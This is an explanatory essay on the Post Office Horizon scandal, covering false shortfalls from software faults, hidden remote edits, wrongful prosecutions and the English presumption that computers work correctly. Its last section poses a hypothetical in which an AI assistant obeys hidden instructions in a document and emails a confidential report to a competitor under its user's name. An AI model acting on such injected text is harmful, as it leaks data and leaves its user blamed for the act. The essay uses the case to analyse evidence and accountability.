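A group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, took the Post Office to the High Court. The judge, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so on many occasions. One of the faults covered by Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, appeared at Dalmellington in Scotland. Someone there was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash when the screen seemed to stick. Each further press of the Enter key recorded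 the delivery again, until Horizon had four deliveries. Leaving out all other transactions,

$$D = 8{,}000 - 32{,}000 = -24{,}000$$

So the branch appeared to have lost £24,000 that it had never received. Unlike the false entries at the banks, which had hidden real losses from the people in charge, Horizon's showed losses that had never happened, and the Post Office pursued the sub-postmasters for them.

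When sub-postmasters complained, the Post Office had long told them that Horizon was "robust", according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020). Fraser concluded that the original version was not at all robust. He thought the online version was better but still questionable in its early years, and that the version in use by the time of the trial was much more reliable.

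### Who else could change a branch's accounts

The Post Office's case against an individual usually depended on who had entered the transactions as well as on what they added up to. If only the sub-postmaster and her staff could enter transactions, one of them had to be responsible for a shortfall. In 2015 the Post Office was still publicly denying that it or Fujitsu could edit transactions a branch had already recorded.

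That was untrue. Fraser found that Fujitsu's support staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the original version of Horizon, they could insert a transaction that appeared to come from the branch. The Post Office's side changed its evidence on this during the litigation, partly because a former Fujitsu engineer had described how the work was done.

Nobody can now say how often such changes caused a shortfall. Until 2015, Fujitsu's logs of its most privileged users recorded only when someone logged on and off, so an auditor could establish that a member of staff had been in the system on a given day but not what they did there.

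Software could also act under a sub-postmaster's name without anyone's involvement. At a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, a connection failed in 2012 while a customer was paying a telephone bill of about £76. Horizon's recovery process reversed the payment automatically, but the data the Post Office normally consulted made it look as though the sub-postmaster had reversed it. A Post Office analyst who examined the case in 2013 worried that these records did not clearly separate the system's corrections from a person's. An investigator could easily have concluded that the sub-postmaster had cancelled the bill and kept the customer's cash.

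### From a shortfall to a conviction

Sub-postmasters could not start a new accounting period until they had dealt with any shortfall in the old one. They could pay the money or accept it as a debt, but Horizon had no button for disputing it. Some who could do neither declared cash they didn't have so that their branches could open the next morning. These false declarations gave the Post Office evidence for charges of false accounting.

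The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself, so the organisation that claimed the money also decided what to look into and what to disclose. Many sub-postmasters recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting because the Post Office would then drop a theft charge.

In 2010, Seema Misra's lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and asked for more of its data, while a Fujitsu engineer gave expert evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021 along with 38 others. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing.

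Mayer Brown (2025) cites more than 900 reported convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That increase should have made the Post Office suspect the new system. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office kept treating its data as accurate.

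### The presumption that the computer was working

English criminal courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require the party relying on a computer's output to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output.

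The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office complained about section 69 to the Law Commission, the body that advises on legal reform, saying that prosecutions of sub-postmasters might fail on the rule's "technical requirements". The Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption replaced section 69 in 2000, the year Horizon reached the branches.

There are respectable arguments for the presumption. Almost every criminal case now involves computer-produced evidence, and proving that each machine worked would take a great deal of court time, when faults usually have no bearing on the case. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes ministers from two successive governments who gave this reason in almost the same words. A defendant can also rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and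 the other side then has to prove that it was working.

That requirement sounds modest, but a sub-postmaster had almost no way to meet it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that the evidence for a rebuttal is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, in which its staff described Horizon's faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office resisted giving it even to the 555 claimants, who had a large legal team. A sub-postmaster facing trial alone would probably not have known the log existed.

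The presumption also invites a mistake about probability. A system can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach a court, because only the odd results get there. Suppose that 11,500 branches submit accounts every month, which makes 138,000 sets of accounts a year. Suppose also that a bug causes a large false shortfall in one set in 10,000 and theft causes a real one in one set in 5,000. These rates are invented, but they give

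$$P(\text{bug} \mid \text{shortfall}) = \frac{1/10{,}000}{1/10{,}000 + 1/5{,}000} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Horizon would then produce no false shortfall in 99.99% of accounts, and about 14 of the 42 branches with large shortfalls each year would have lost nothing. An expert for the Post Office used similar averages to argue that bugs could explain very little of the claimants' losses, but Fraser did not accept this.

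A better defence of the presumption is the Ministry's view, reported by the New Law Journal, that the injustice came from deliberate failures to question and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have fixed. Keeping section 69 might not have helped much either. Courts accepted fairly basic testimony that a computer was working, and Fraser noted that Fujitsu's witness statements kept using a standard paragraph worded much like the repealed section. Fujitsu would presumably have given the same assurance if the law had still required it. Disclosure therefore seems more important than the burden of proof, but the presumption also affects disclosure, because a prosecutor who can rely on it has little reason to look for an error log that might weaken the case.

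Reform has been slow. The Ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister acknowledged in a letter that France, Germany and India all require more proof than England does. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the government preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, so the presumption stayed in place. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, asked whether the civil courts would get similar rules. This matters because companies are more likely to sue over an agent's mistake than to see anyone prosecuted for it.

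It is also unclear which records a reform would cover. The Ministry wants it to cover evidence that software generates, expressly including AI, but not material that a device merely captures, such as emails between people. An email that the manager's assistant wrote and sent from her account belongs in the first group but would look like part of the second.

### An agent's act under its user's name

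Suppose the manager's AI assistant follows hidden instructions in a document and uses her credential to email a confidential report to a competitor. The mail service's log lists her as the sender, so the company dismisses her and the police investigate.

The presumption about computers hurts her less directly than it hurt the sub-postmasters, because the mail service worked correctly and a message did arrive with her credential at the time shown. The log would probably pass any test of reliability even if England abolished the presumption. The doubtful step is the inference from the account to the person, which the presumption doesn't cover, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that she sent the report and meant to.

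In practice, though, she would need to give the court a reason to doubt the obvious reading, and others hold most of the evidence for that. The assistant's provider may have a transcript that shows the hidden instructions. Her employer controls the settings that let the assistant send mail without asking. Since the assistant isn't high-risk, the AI Act would not require either of them to keep its logs even for six months. Any approval in the record may come from a rule she saved in March and forgot about.

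The uncertainty can also help a guilty person. A manager who had leaked the report herself could blame the assistant, and a company that had let the assistant use her login would find her claim hard to disprove. Under agency law the company may be liable to outsiders in either case, but it still needs to know whom to discipline and what to fix.

An `act` claim in the mail service's own log would settle much of this, as long as the assistant could not also sign in with her password. Lawyers on both sides should ask for the assistant's transcript, the model version and instructions in use at the time, and the provider's list of known faults. They should also ask which administrators and support staff could have acted through her account, and whether the logs record what those people did or only that they logged on.
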